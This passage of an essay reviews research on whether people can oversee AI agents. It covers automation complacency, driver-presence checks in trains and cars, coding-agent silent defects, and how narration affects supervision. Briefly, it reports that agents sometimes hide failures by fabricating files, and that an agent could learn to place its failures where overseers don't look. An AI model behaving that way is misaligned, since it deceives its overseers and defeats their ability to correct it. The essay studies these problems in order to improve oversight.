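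Later experiments support a trade-off between ordinary performance and recovery from failure. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and ranked systems by degree of automation. The degree rises when the machine takes over later stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action, or does more within each stage. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned, but they had less situation awareness and performed worse when it failed.

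The harm was most likely to appear when systems went from analysing information for people to choosing actions for them. An agent that pays bills goes further still, because it also performs the actions it chooses. A tool that only gathered the bills and flagged an unusual amount would be safer. This pattern comes from a few experiments that used quite different tasks, so it is better to treat it as a tendency than as a threshold.

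One possible compromise is to leave some of the work to the person. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a laboratory study of a control task, people benefited most from automation that carried out actions for them, as long as it worked. After it failed, they recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. This is a problem for browser agents, because their appeal is that they do the clicking and typing.

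### Is it a mistake to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove a person was complacent, in the sense that they should have checked more. A person monitoring several things can't watch them all constantly, and it makes sense to look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong. However well they time their checks, they will occasionally miss something in between.

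Suppose an agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, and a user who checks a payment has an 80% chance of noticing an error. Checking takes a minute, which the user values at 30 cents. If a wrong payment costs $50, each check prevents an average loss of 20 cents (1/200 × 0.8 × $50), so the user is right to skip it. If a wrong payment costs $2,000, each check prevents an average loss of $8, and a user who skips it is careless. A user who skips the checks looks equally inattentive and misses the same errors in both cases.

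The objection is serious for the flight simulator experiment, whose main result was how many failures people detected. People whose routine kept changing had a good reason to look at the gauges more often, so they may have detected more failures because they adjusted sensibly. The result doesn't establish how often the other group should have looked.

To tell complacency from a sensible decision to check less, researchers would need to record what people check as well as what they miss. They would then have to work out how often a well-informed person with the same tasks would check, given the error rate, the harm an error would do and the value of the other work. Complacency means checking less often than that, whether or not the person misses any errors.

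With agents, a simpler test would be to vary only the stakes. Sensible users should open the payee's details more often for a $2,000 payment than for a $50 one. If they approve both equally quickly, their behaviour is hard to defend as a careful use of time.

Bahner and colleagues collected evidence closer to the right kind than the simulator study did, because they recorded which readings the students opened before accepting a diagnosis. The students opened fewer readings than they needed to verify the diagnosis, which looks like complacency in the strict sense. Moray and Inagaki could still object that complete verification is too high a standard for an aid that is nearly always right.

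Their argument is weaker when users don't know the error rate. A user has to estimate it from past runs, which are little help in predicting prompt injection because an attacker chooses when and where it happens. Fifty correct payments are decent evidence that the agent can fill in a form, but they don't show how it would respond to its first malicious invoice.

Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that the user isn't to blame. The error gets through whether the user skipped the check sensibly or carelessly. If a developer relies on users to catch mistakes, and checking isn't worth their time, the safety measure will fail even though everyone is behaving reasonably.

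### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 position paper on AI agents that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing an agent gradually destroys the abilities that oversight requires. This is a stronger claim than that people watch machines badly.

An extension of Bainbridge's argument is that people who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise the task. They become less able to judge the agent's work, so they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Beginners may be worse off than experts because they never develop the skill.

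The next step in the argument has no counterpart in Bainbridge's plants. Developers commonly train AI models on people's reactions to them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries and plans make the next overseers less careful, and their approvals also go back into training. An agent that could predict what people don't inspect might also confine its failures to those parts of its work.

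Most of the evidence on this question comes from settings other than agent supervision. The claims about lost awareness and skill rest largely on research into older automation. Other claims rest on research into chatbots, including findings that users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but that study didn't test whether they became worse at finding errors.

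There is less evidence about people who supervise AI agents, and most of it concerns programmers. In one study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review. In first-person accounts, developers complain that the work is stultifying and feels like babysitting. Other researchers have shown that agents sometimes hide failures, for instance by fabricating files, which makes oversight harder, though this finding is about the agents rather than their supervisors.

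These findings show that some overseers use risky shortcuts and dislike the job, but not that the job made them less capable. To show that, researchers would have to test how well people find errors in an agent's work, have some of them supervise agents for several months while the others do the same work by hand, and then test everyone again. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such experiment with agents. They present the training loop as a possibility and don't report that anyone has observed it from start to finish.

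Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that users have much more to keep track of with an agent, because it asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, whereas a search engine returns results for them to judge. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents keep changing. The first reply explains why adapting would be harder, but doesn't show that it's impossible. The second is more persuasive, because a user who has learned the typical errors of one agent may have to start again with its successor.

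They have a better case against developers who expect clearer explanations to be enough. More detailed logs and reasoning text give people more to read, and users rarely engage with every detail. The explanation may also be wrong, or users may form an opinion from it before they have looked at the facts.

The evidence for short-term effects is much stronger than the evidence for lasting ones. Researchers have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets during long watches, when targets are rare, and when other work competes for their attention. A person supervising an agent can face all three conditions at once. Breaks and feedback can reverse some of this decline within a session. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about lasting harm, a rested user would still be a worse overseer than before they started using agents, and requiring them to stay at the screen would not restore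 what they had lost.

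## Does being present show that someone is paying attention?

Software can't measure attention directly, so an agent designed to pause when nobody is watching has to rely on a presence signal, which can be wrong in two ways. A user who nudges the mouse while watching television can keep the agent running without effective oversight. The agent can also pause when a user sits still to read a long invoice, interrupting someone who was overseeing it properly.

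A sign of presence is evidence of attention only to the extent that attentive people produce it more often than inattentive people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user pays attention for 50 minutes out of 100, and touches the mouse or keyboard in 70% of the attentive minutes and 50% of the others. An agent that works only in minutes with some input would work for 60 minutes, and the user would be attentive in 35 of them, or 58%, compared with 50% if there were no check. The agent would also stop for 15 minutes while the user was paying attention. If the user learned to touch the mouse just as often when distracted, input would no longer be evidence of attention.

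### Pedals and buttons in train cabs

Railways have used presence signals since the early twentieth century. A dead-man's device detects the driver's weight on a pedal or grip on a handle, and applies the brakes when the pressure stops. A vigilance device, also called an alerter, checks for actions over time. If the driver hasn't touched the controls for a set interval, a light or buzzer comes on, and the train brakes unless the driver responds within a few seconds, usually by pressing a button.

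A crash in Australia showed that a dead-man's pedal can fail to detect that a driver is incapacitated. On 31 January 2003, a commuter train left the track at high speed on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six passengers. The official inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a heart attack and that the weight of his legs had probably held the pedal in position, so the brakes never came on.

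A vigilance device would probably have stopped that train, because an unconscious driver can't press a button. It helps less when the driver is awake but thinking about something else. Pressing a button when a buzzer sounds takes little thought, and a driver who does it hundreds of times a week may do it without looking at the track.

Watch mode's triggers differ in much the same way. Keeping the tab active in Atlas was like resting a foot on a pedal, while Operator's inactivity check was closer to a vigilance device. The check would eventually detect that a user had left, but it could not distinguish an absent user from one who was reading without touching anything.

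### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

Partly automated cars steer and control their own speed while the driver is still responsible for watching the road and taking over. Carmakers check for the driver with sensors in the steering wheel, cameras aimed at the face, or both.

A driver who is watching the road and holding the wheel can still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 106 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the way. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities didn't prevent these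 crashes either.

Victor and colleagues blame mismatched expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. The figure should be read with some caution, because it includes collisions with the bag, which a driver might reasonably decide to run over, and people may take a hazard on a test track less seriously than one on a highway. But it shows that visual attention isn't enough. A user watching an agent could similarly read an unfamiliar company name on a payment page and assume the agent has a good reason for paying it.

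Drivers also learn what a presence signal responds to. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot as they drove a Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked for the driver only by measuring turning force on the wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it showed a reminder, then escalated to louder alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

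According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the 14 people triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register. So the sensor often failed to detect even hands, which is easier than detecting attention.

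Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they had before a reminder escalated, so the drop in escalations didn't mean they had become more attentive. Around the alerts, they spent more time looking away from the road, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once an alert had stopped.

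The sample was small, there was no comparison group, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The pattern is still a reason to interpret watch mode data cautiously. If OpenAI had reported that pauses per run were falling, the drop could have meant that users were watching more closely or that they had become better at passing the software's checks.

In a second IIHS study, 29 people each drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. In an earlier study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start.

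Reminders can still be useful. Victor and colleagues found that they kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and drivers in the Tesla study usually responded within about three seconds. Alexandra Mueller, who led that study, called escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but wanted safeguards to ensure that the change led to more attentive driving.

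The Volvo study is weaker evidence that reminders help. Two groups became more distracted during the month, while a third group, whose cars had updated attention reminders, did not. But the third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, and the researchers had recruited its members partly because they drove a lot on highways. The researchers couldn't say whether the software made a difference.

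Reminders also can't help if nobody acts on the evidence of inattention. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, had a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the driver had failed to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also faulted Uber's supervision of its drivers. Uber could check afterwards what its drivers had been doing but rarely did, and reviewing a recording later could not have stopped the car during the trip.

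### What an eye camera can miss

Drivers can pass a steering-wheel check by nudging the wheel, so tracking their gaze seems like the obvious remedy. Ford does this in BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera tracks their eyes. The software divides the driver's surroundings into zones and counts the driver as attentive only when looking at the windshield. If the driver looks elsewhere for too long, the system shows a warning, sounds a chime and adds vibration, and eventually slows or stops the car.

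NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 in which this check failed. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford covered about 550 feet while its driver looked back and forth between the road and the console, which would have shown his navigation directions. He looked at the console for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

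The driver had therefore watched the road for one second out of five. The software still classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert. Its timer allowed five seconds of looking away but reset whenever he glanced at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. In a photograph the camera took two seconds before the impact, his left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open.

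The rule caused the error as much as the camera did. If the software had added up the time he spent looking away, it would have counted four seconds out of five. This is why the NTSB wants driver monitors to evaluate patterns of glances over longer periods. A stricter rule would probably interrupt more drivers who were checking their mirrors or speed, but a developer can reduce that problem by treating such glances differently from long looks at a console.

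The Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, revealed a different weakness. The Ford's driver was impaired by substance use, was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and had probably been distracted by her phone. BlueCruise didn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object in the same line of sight, so she could have used her phone there without receiving an alert. A webcam that checks whether an agent's user is facing the screen would have the same problem, since the user could be reading a different window or not reading at all.

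These investigations cover only failures, so they can't show how often a BlueCruise alert brings a driver's eyes back to the road in time. An eye camera can detect a long look at the back seat, which a steering-wheel sensor can't. But the crashes show that a developer can measure gaze correctly and still set a rule that accepts distracted people.

### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its US models equipped with Autopilot, about two million cars. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and sent out a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" in how Autopilot kept drivers engaged, according to The Washington Times (2024).

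Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and raises concerns about the agency's first tests of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. If people can switch off their own presence check, it mainly protects those who already want to be careful.

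Newer Teslas use a cabin camera to check on the driver. With the camera obscured, the regulator could not find any difference in how the warnings began before and after the update, according to a letter quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The update may still have had an effect when the camera was unobstructed, but covering the camera could remove at least part of whatever the update had added. A safer design would treat a blocked camera as evidence that the driver isn't paying attention.

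By January 2026, Tesla had updated the software on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether drivers became more attentive. It is unclear whether NHTSA has closed its inquiry into the remedy.

In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the government to act on drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of such drivers, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether regulators had tested the cars' safeguards with the camera obstructed and with drivers wearing hats or sunglasses. The videos can't show how common the problem is, because people are unlikely to film drives in which the safeguards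 work, and some of the drivers may have been pretending.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, faces separate investigations. One covers nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly when fog or other conditions prevented its road cameras from detecting hazards. In March 2026, the regulator raised this investigation to a level that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). The quality of a driver's attention matters most when the system doesn't detect that it needs help, because the driver then has to notice without a prompt.

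### Thirty-six programmers who never left the room

The closest evidence from AI agents comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), a laboratory study of 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each person used a coding agent to complete six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, contained a silent defect once and failed visibly once, in an order that varied between people.

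A silent defect is an error in an agent's work that triggers no warning and passes the visible checks. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A member who was charged $40 and then refunded $40 would still show a total of $40. The code still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

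The researchers measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight was how volunteers rated their own work, on five-point scales for confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight was what they visibly did to check the agent, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements or running extra tests. Effective oversight was whether they found and fixed the defect. The volunteers also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures.

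People were at the screen for all 71 silent defects with a usable result, and resolved 28 of them (39%). In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), the person rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of the people who missed a defect had checked something. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 tasks got:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
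| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

People fixed another two defects without targeted checks, which brings the total to 28. The largest drop is from the number of tasks where people checked something to the number where they checked the right thing. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A presence signal would count all of this as activity. In five tasks, people got a result that exposed the error but misread the result, like the drivers who looked at an obstacle and hit it.

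Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This pattern would make sense if the difficulty lies in recognising a fault, because using an agent doesn't necessarily teach a person what correct code looks like.

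### When careful people look idle

The most awkward result for watch mode is that people spent more of their time not typing when they resolved a silent defect (62.2% on average) than when they missed it (42.5%). They also spent longer on the tasks they resolved, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing for a resolved defect and 2.5 minutes for a missed one.

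The most likely explanation is that people stop typing to read and think. Fixing the defects they find may also account for some of the extra minutes, and waiting for the agent to revise its code could add to the time without typing. The researchers don't claim to know what people were thinking during the gaps. But a pause rule based only on typing would have interrupted the more successful overseers more often.

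Mouse movement may be less biased. How far and how fast people moved the cursor didn't distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. A timer that also counted mouse movement might be less prone to interrupting careful readers unfairly, but the same result suggests that movement would be little help in identifying who was overseeing the agent well.

Gaze and body measures did no better. Across the whole group, people who resolved a defect made fewer eye fixations than those who missed it, about 147 a minute compared with 167. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute during the task they got right. A single threshold for everyone would have misclassified many of them. The heart and breathing measures didn't reliably separate resolved defects from missed ones, and mostly reflected people settling down as the session went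 on.

These gaze measures describe how the eyes moved over a whole task. They don't record whether someone looked at the faulty line. A system that knew which part of the screen mattered might get more from the same data, but if the software knew which line was faulty, it could warn the user.

Asking people directly is only slightly more useful. People were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they resolved one. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative when compared with their usual ratings. The 16 people with one success and one miss rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task they got right. But people who generally gave high ratings weren't necessarily more thorough than those who gave low ones. An agent would therefore need a history of a user's answers before it could learn much from a new one, and the user would have to keep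 answering honestly.

### Does a visible mistake wake people up?

In interviews before the experiment, people described failures that jolted them into checking. One said that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it". The experiment gives mixed support to the idea that failures prompt people to check. Seeing the agent fail did not raise detection of the silent defect overall, which was 38.9% when the defect came before a visible failure and 40% when it came after.

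Timing may matter, though. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correctly completed task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues read this as a sign that people become more careful after a failure and relax again after a single success. That would fit older research on automation complacency and would mean that a warning helps only briefly.

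The evidence for such a quick decline is thin. The 11 cases came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the detection rate in that group. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Some tasks were also much harder than others, with detection ranging from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Everyone had seen at least one visible failure by the second round, which makes it harder to compare results before and after such a failure.

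Feedback seems to have had a larger effect. After the first round, people saw how their first three solutions had performed, and detection then rose from 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) to 18 of 35 (51%). They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defects more often. Practice and suspicion may both have contributed. One person concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", which a household user with a routine bill has no reason to think.

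The experiment shows that people who are present and active can miss errors while feeling confident, but the results don't transfer directly to watch mode. The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the errors, and at least one participant checked less because the tasks felt unimportant. People mostly reviewed code the agent had already written, so they could take their time, while someone watching a browser agent has to keep up with it. The researchers never paused the agent when a user was idle or compared different timeouts, so the experiment can't show how many errors a pause would have prevented.

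### Active tab, input or gaze?

The presence signals available to an agent's developer fail in different ways.

| Signal | What it detects | Whom it wrongly accepts | Whom it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active tab | That the page is selected in the browser | A user who has left the room with the page open | A user who opens another tab to check an invoice |
| Recent input | Movement of the mouse, a key press or a touch | A user who nudges the mouse while doing something else | A user who reads or thinks without touching anything |
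| Gaze | That the eyes point towards the screen | A user who stares at the page, or reads another window | A user who looks down at a paper bill, or whose glasses confuse the camera |

An active tab is the weakest evidence of presence, since it doesn't show what is happening in front of the computer. Requiring one can also penalise good oversight. Someone checking an account number may need to look up last month's payment in another tab, which counts as leaving under a rule like Atlas's.

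Checking for recent input is a better way to detect that the user has left, but how well it works depends on the timeout. A 30-second timeout would interrupt many people who were reading, and they would soon learn to move the mouse just to prevent this. With a ten-minute timeout, an agent could finish a payment long before the software detected that the user had gone. A sensible timeout would depend on how quickly the agent could do harm, which varies from page to page.

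Tracking the user's gaze comes closest to showing whether they are paying attention, and it is the hardest check to pass out of habit. But it requires a camera pointed at the user's face, which many people would refuse to leave on while they do their banking. Even with a camera, the developer has to decide how much looking is enough, as the San Antonio crash showed.

Combining signals can reduce some of these errors. For example, an agent could require both an active tab and some input within the last few minutes, which would catch a user who leaves to make coffee. But requiring every signal also rejects users whenever any one signal fails, and accepting any signal lets users through if they meet only the easiest requirement.

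### Where agents differ from cars

The biggest difference is that an agent can often stop without causing harm. A car that stops in a highway lane becomes a hazard, and both BlueCruise crashes involved cars hitting stationary vehicles. BlueCruise therefore warns the driver for several seconds before it slows down. An agent halfway through a payment form can usually wait, and the user loses only a little time.

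A developer of agents can therefore tolerate more false rejections than a carmaker can. If a mistaken pause takes ten seconds of the user's time and an unwatched error could cost them $2,000, it makes sense to pause even when the user is probably there. Doing the same in a car on a highway would be reckless. But people will put up with only so much interruption before they find a way around it, as the Tesla drivers did.

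It isn't always safe for an agent to stop partway through a task. The user may lose a seat that a booking site holds for only ten minutes, or end up with half their customer records in a new database and half in the old one. For tasks like these, the agent needs to reach a safe point before it stops, or check that someone is there before it begins.

A well-timed pause also gives an agent's user far more time to react than the few seconds a driver going 75 miles per hour has after noticing a stationary car.

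In another respect, the driver has the easier job. Anyone who looks at the road can recognise a stationary car, even if they don't always act on it. Someone watching an agent may see a forged account number that looks like any other, or a silent defect that looks like working code. They may watch more closely than most drivers watch the road and still see no reason to stop the agent.

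## What do people catch when they watch an agent and read its narration?

An agent's narration can give a user a reason to step in, if the narration is true and the user reads it in time. For example, a forged account number looks more suspicious if the agent writes "Using the new account number from the latest email". People can also catch mistakes just by looking at the page, and researchers have tested this with Operator.

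### Sixteen websites built to mislead

For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites that imitated shops, social media and video services. Each site contained one dark pattern, a deceptive design that pushes users towards a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns.

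Operator was OpenAI's first browser agent, so current agents may make different mistakes and display their work differently. People also watched recordings instead of live runs. They could pause the video where a real user would answer an approval request, let it play on if they approved, or skip the task if they objected. Tang and colleagues call this a "watch mode", but they tested supervision without any automatic pause when a person looked away.

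The table gives the share of people who avoided each trick. It leaves out four patterns that everyone avoided in both conditions.

| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Bait and switch | 70% | 92% |
| Repeated interruptions | 83% | 100% |
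| Emotional words or images | 83% | 100% |
| Layout that favours one option | 91% | 100% |
| False claims of scarcity or popularity | 91% | 100% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Misleading claims about what other people chose | 100% | 91% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often when they supervised Operator, and two less often. The average avoidance rate rose from 72% to 85%. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one person could change a pattern's rate by about nine points, and small differences mean little.

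Some of the improvement came from Operator itself. In an earlier phase with no human supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings resembled those runs, a supervisor could have avoided those 11 patterns by letting the video play. On average, people working alone avoided them 90% of the time, and people supervising avoided them 98% of the time.

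The other five patterns are a better test of the person because Operator was cautious about them and handed the decision back. They were the harmful setting, the confusing question, the forced disclosure, the disguised information and the optional registration. On average, people avoided them 33% of the time when working alone and 54% of the time when supervising Operator. Supervision seems to have helped, but people supervising still fell for them nearly half the time.

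Supervisors usually stepped in at the first sign of something unexpected, such as Operator failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They often ended the task then, which protected them from tricks they hadn't identified. Otherwise, they tended to accept what Operator did. This caution works well when an agent behaves oddly, but much less well when it accepts a harmful setting while filling in a form as usual.

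### What the supervisors stopped looking at

When people supervised Operator, they said they had not noticed a dark pattern 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The gap is small, but the interviews suggest a reason for it. Four people said they had looked only at the item Operator selected and had overlooked manipulative claims about other products. Two others inspected only the tab that Operator had opened. One person said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

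People narrowed their attention to the path the agent took, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunneling. This isn't always harmful, because people can't be misled by a false scarcity claim they never read. But it matters when the agent has missed a better option. One supervisor accepted Operator's choice of trash bags and realised only on revisiting the site that they might be too small.

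Supervisors were much better at noticing when the result contradicted the request. All of them dealt with the extra item in the cart, which is easy to recognise as a mistake if you asked for one item and see two. To spot the other tricks, they had to read parts of the page that Operator had given them no reason to look at.

### What activity narration looks like

Agents narrate their work in different ways. Operator mainly reported its actions and gave reasons only if the user asked, whereas Anthropic's computer-use agent included a rationale in its conversation log by default. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI shows users a summary of GPT-5's reasoning, in a menu they can open in ChatGPT, but its openly released model gpt-oss-20b exposes the full text. When a run ends, the agent usually adds a completion report, a final message about what it has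 done.

"Opening the March invoice" shows a user what the agent is doing. Adding "because the April one is missing" also reveals an assumption that the user can correct. In the dark patterns study, 13 of the 22 participants said they had to guess why Operator made its choices, and one assumed that it had picked the cheapest product.

Narration helps during a run only if people can follow it at the agent's speed and it matches what the agent does.

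### Can people keep up with the text?

Operator showed its narration next to its browser, so supervisors had to divide their attention between the two. Eight people said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Some relied only on the text, which made them dependent on its accuracy.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an agent acts every four seconds and writes 25 words about each action, or 375 words a minute, and its user reads 240 words a minute. After five minutes, the user is 675 words behind and is reading about something the agent did almost two minutes earlier. If that action was a payment, it has already gone through. Reading constantly has also left the user no time to look at the page.

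In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company about waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. This sometimes worked. For example, one of them stopped a run after noticing the agent "looking at the wrong folder".

But most people found the trace illegible, and watching it often felt like a waste of time. One person missed the end of runs "all the time", even when watching for it. Another, who had no technical background, couldn't evaluate the agent's work and said "I basically trust it". These recollections can't establish what share of errors anyone caught, but they show that people who use agents every day and want to catch mistakes struggle to do so from the text they get.

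Showing people all of the reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test with help from an AI model. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models performed equally well, including some the models got wrong.

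People who saw summaries did no better than people who saw only answers, but they trusted the model more and enjoyed using it more. This comparison is fairly well controlled because both groups used GPT-5. People who saw the full reasoning did worse than the answer-only group. However, they used gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5 and could submit a solution without revealing the model's answer, so the length of the text may not be the cause.

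All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done, and the full-reasoning group did so the most. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that when an explanation is easy to read, people think they understand the problem. Their participants solved puzzles and did not supervise an agent, but the result is a reason for developers not to judge narration by whether users like it, since a summary can make people feel better informed without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

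Breaking the text into clear steps helps only partly. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a test in which 50 people examined reasoning in several formats, some with planted errors. Even in the two formats designed to show an explicit plan, only 60% and 64% recognised where the reasoning changed direction. People also disagreed about which steps mattered. They did not have to keep up with an agent that was already carrying out its next action.

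The reasoning text that helps a model most may be hard for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), researchers trained models on several kinds of reasoning text and asked people to rate each kind. Models trained on long passages from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate, but people rated those passages the least comprehensible and the most mentally demanding, and found summaries easier. A developer can therefore have good reasons to let a model reason at length and show users a summary, but users then depend on the summary to include what they need to know.

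Users who wait until the agent has finished can read at their own pace, though participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) still missed small but important errors.

### Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent

Pu and colleagues used their interviews to design Sidecar, a chat panel that sits in the same browser tab as the agent. A separate AI model reads the agent's conversation, reasoning text and work in progress, then lists choices the user never specified. While an agent builds a website for organising a shared meal, Sidecar might point out the agent's formula for the number of dishes. The user can open the relevant code, ask questions or draft the next instruction, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work by itself.

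Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar with 16 people, half of whom made short videos and half built small web tools. Everyone did one task with Sidecar and another without it, spending about 15 minutes on each. The researchers encouraged them to do whatever they would normally do while waiting.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
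| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" (median, 1–7) | 6 | 3 |
| "I felt involved in what the AI was doing" (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |

People stayed because they had something useful to do, even though the agent would have kept running if they left. If the agent had paused whenever its user left the tab, it would have stopped in almost half of the waits without Sidecar and in one in nine with it.

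The extra mental demand came partly from having to think about their own project, which people welcomed, and partly from working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the agent's work. People found suggestions about work too far ahead tiring, and one participant described a loop in which each suggestion prompted another before they had dealt with the last. It is unclear whether people would keep up this effort over an afternoon, since the median wait was little more than a minute and five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement.

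The researchers didn't plant errors or count how many people caught, so the experiment can't show whether Sidecar improves effective oversight. The nearest measure was a survey item about noticing choices the AI had made without being asked. The median rose from 5 to 6 out of 7, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). People's ratings of how well they understood what the AI was doing didn't change reliably either.

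In terms of the earlier formula, Sidecar increased presence and probably attention, but its effect on recognition is unknown. Many participants said they looked at the panel more than at the code in the main chat, so it may also have drawn attention away from the original work. If so, they would be relying on a second model to notice the choice that mattered.

### Does the text match what the agent did?

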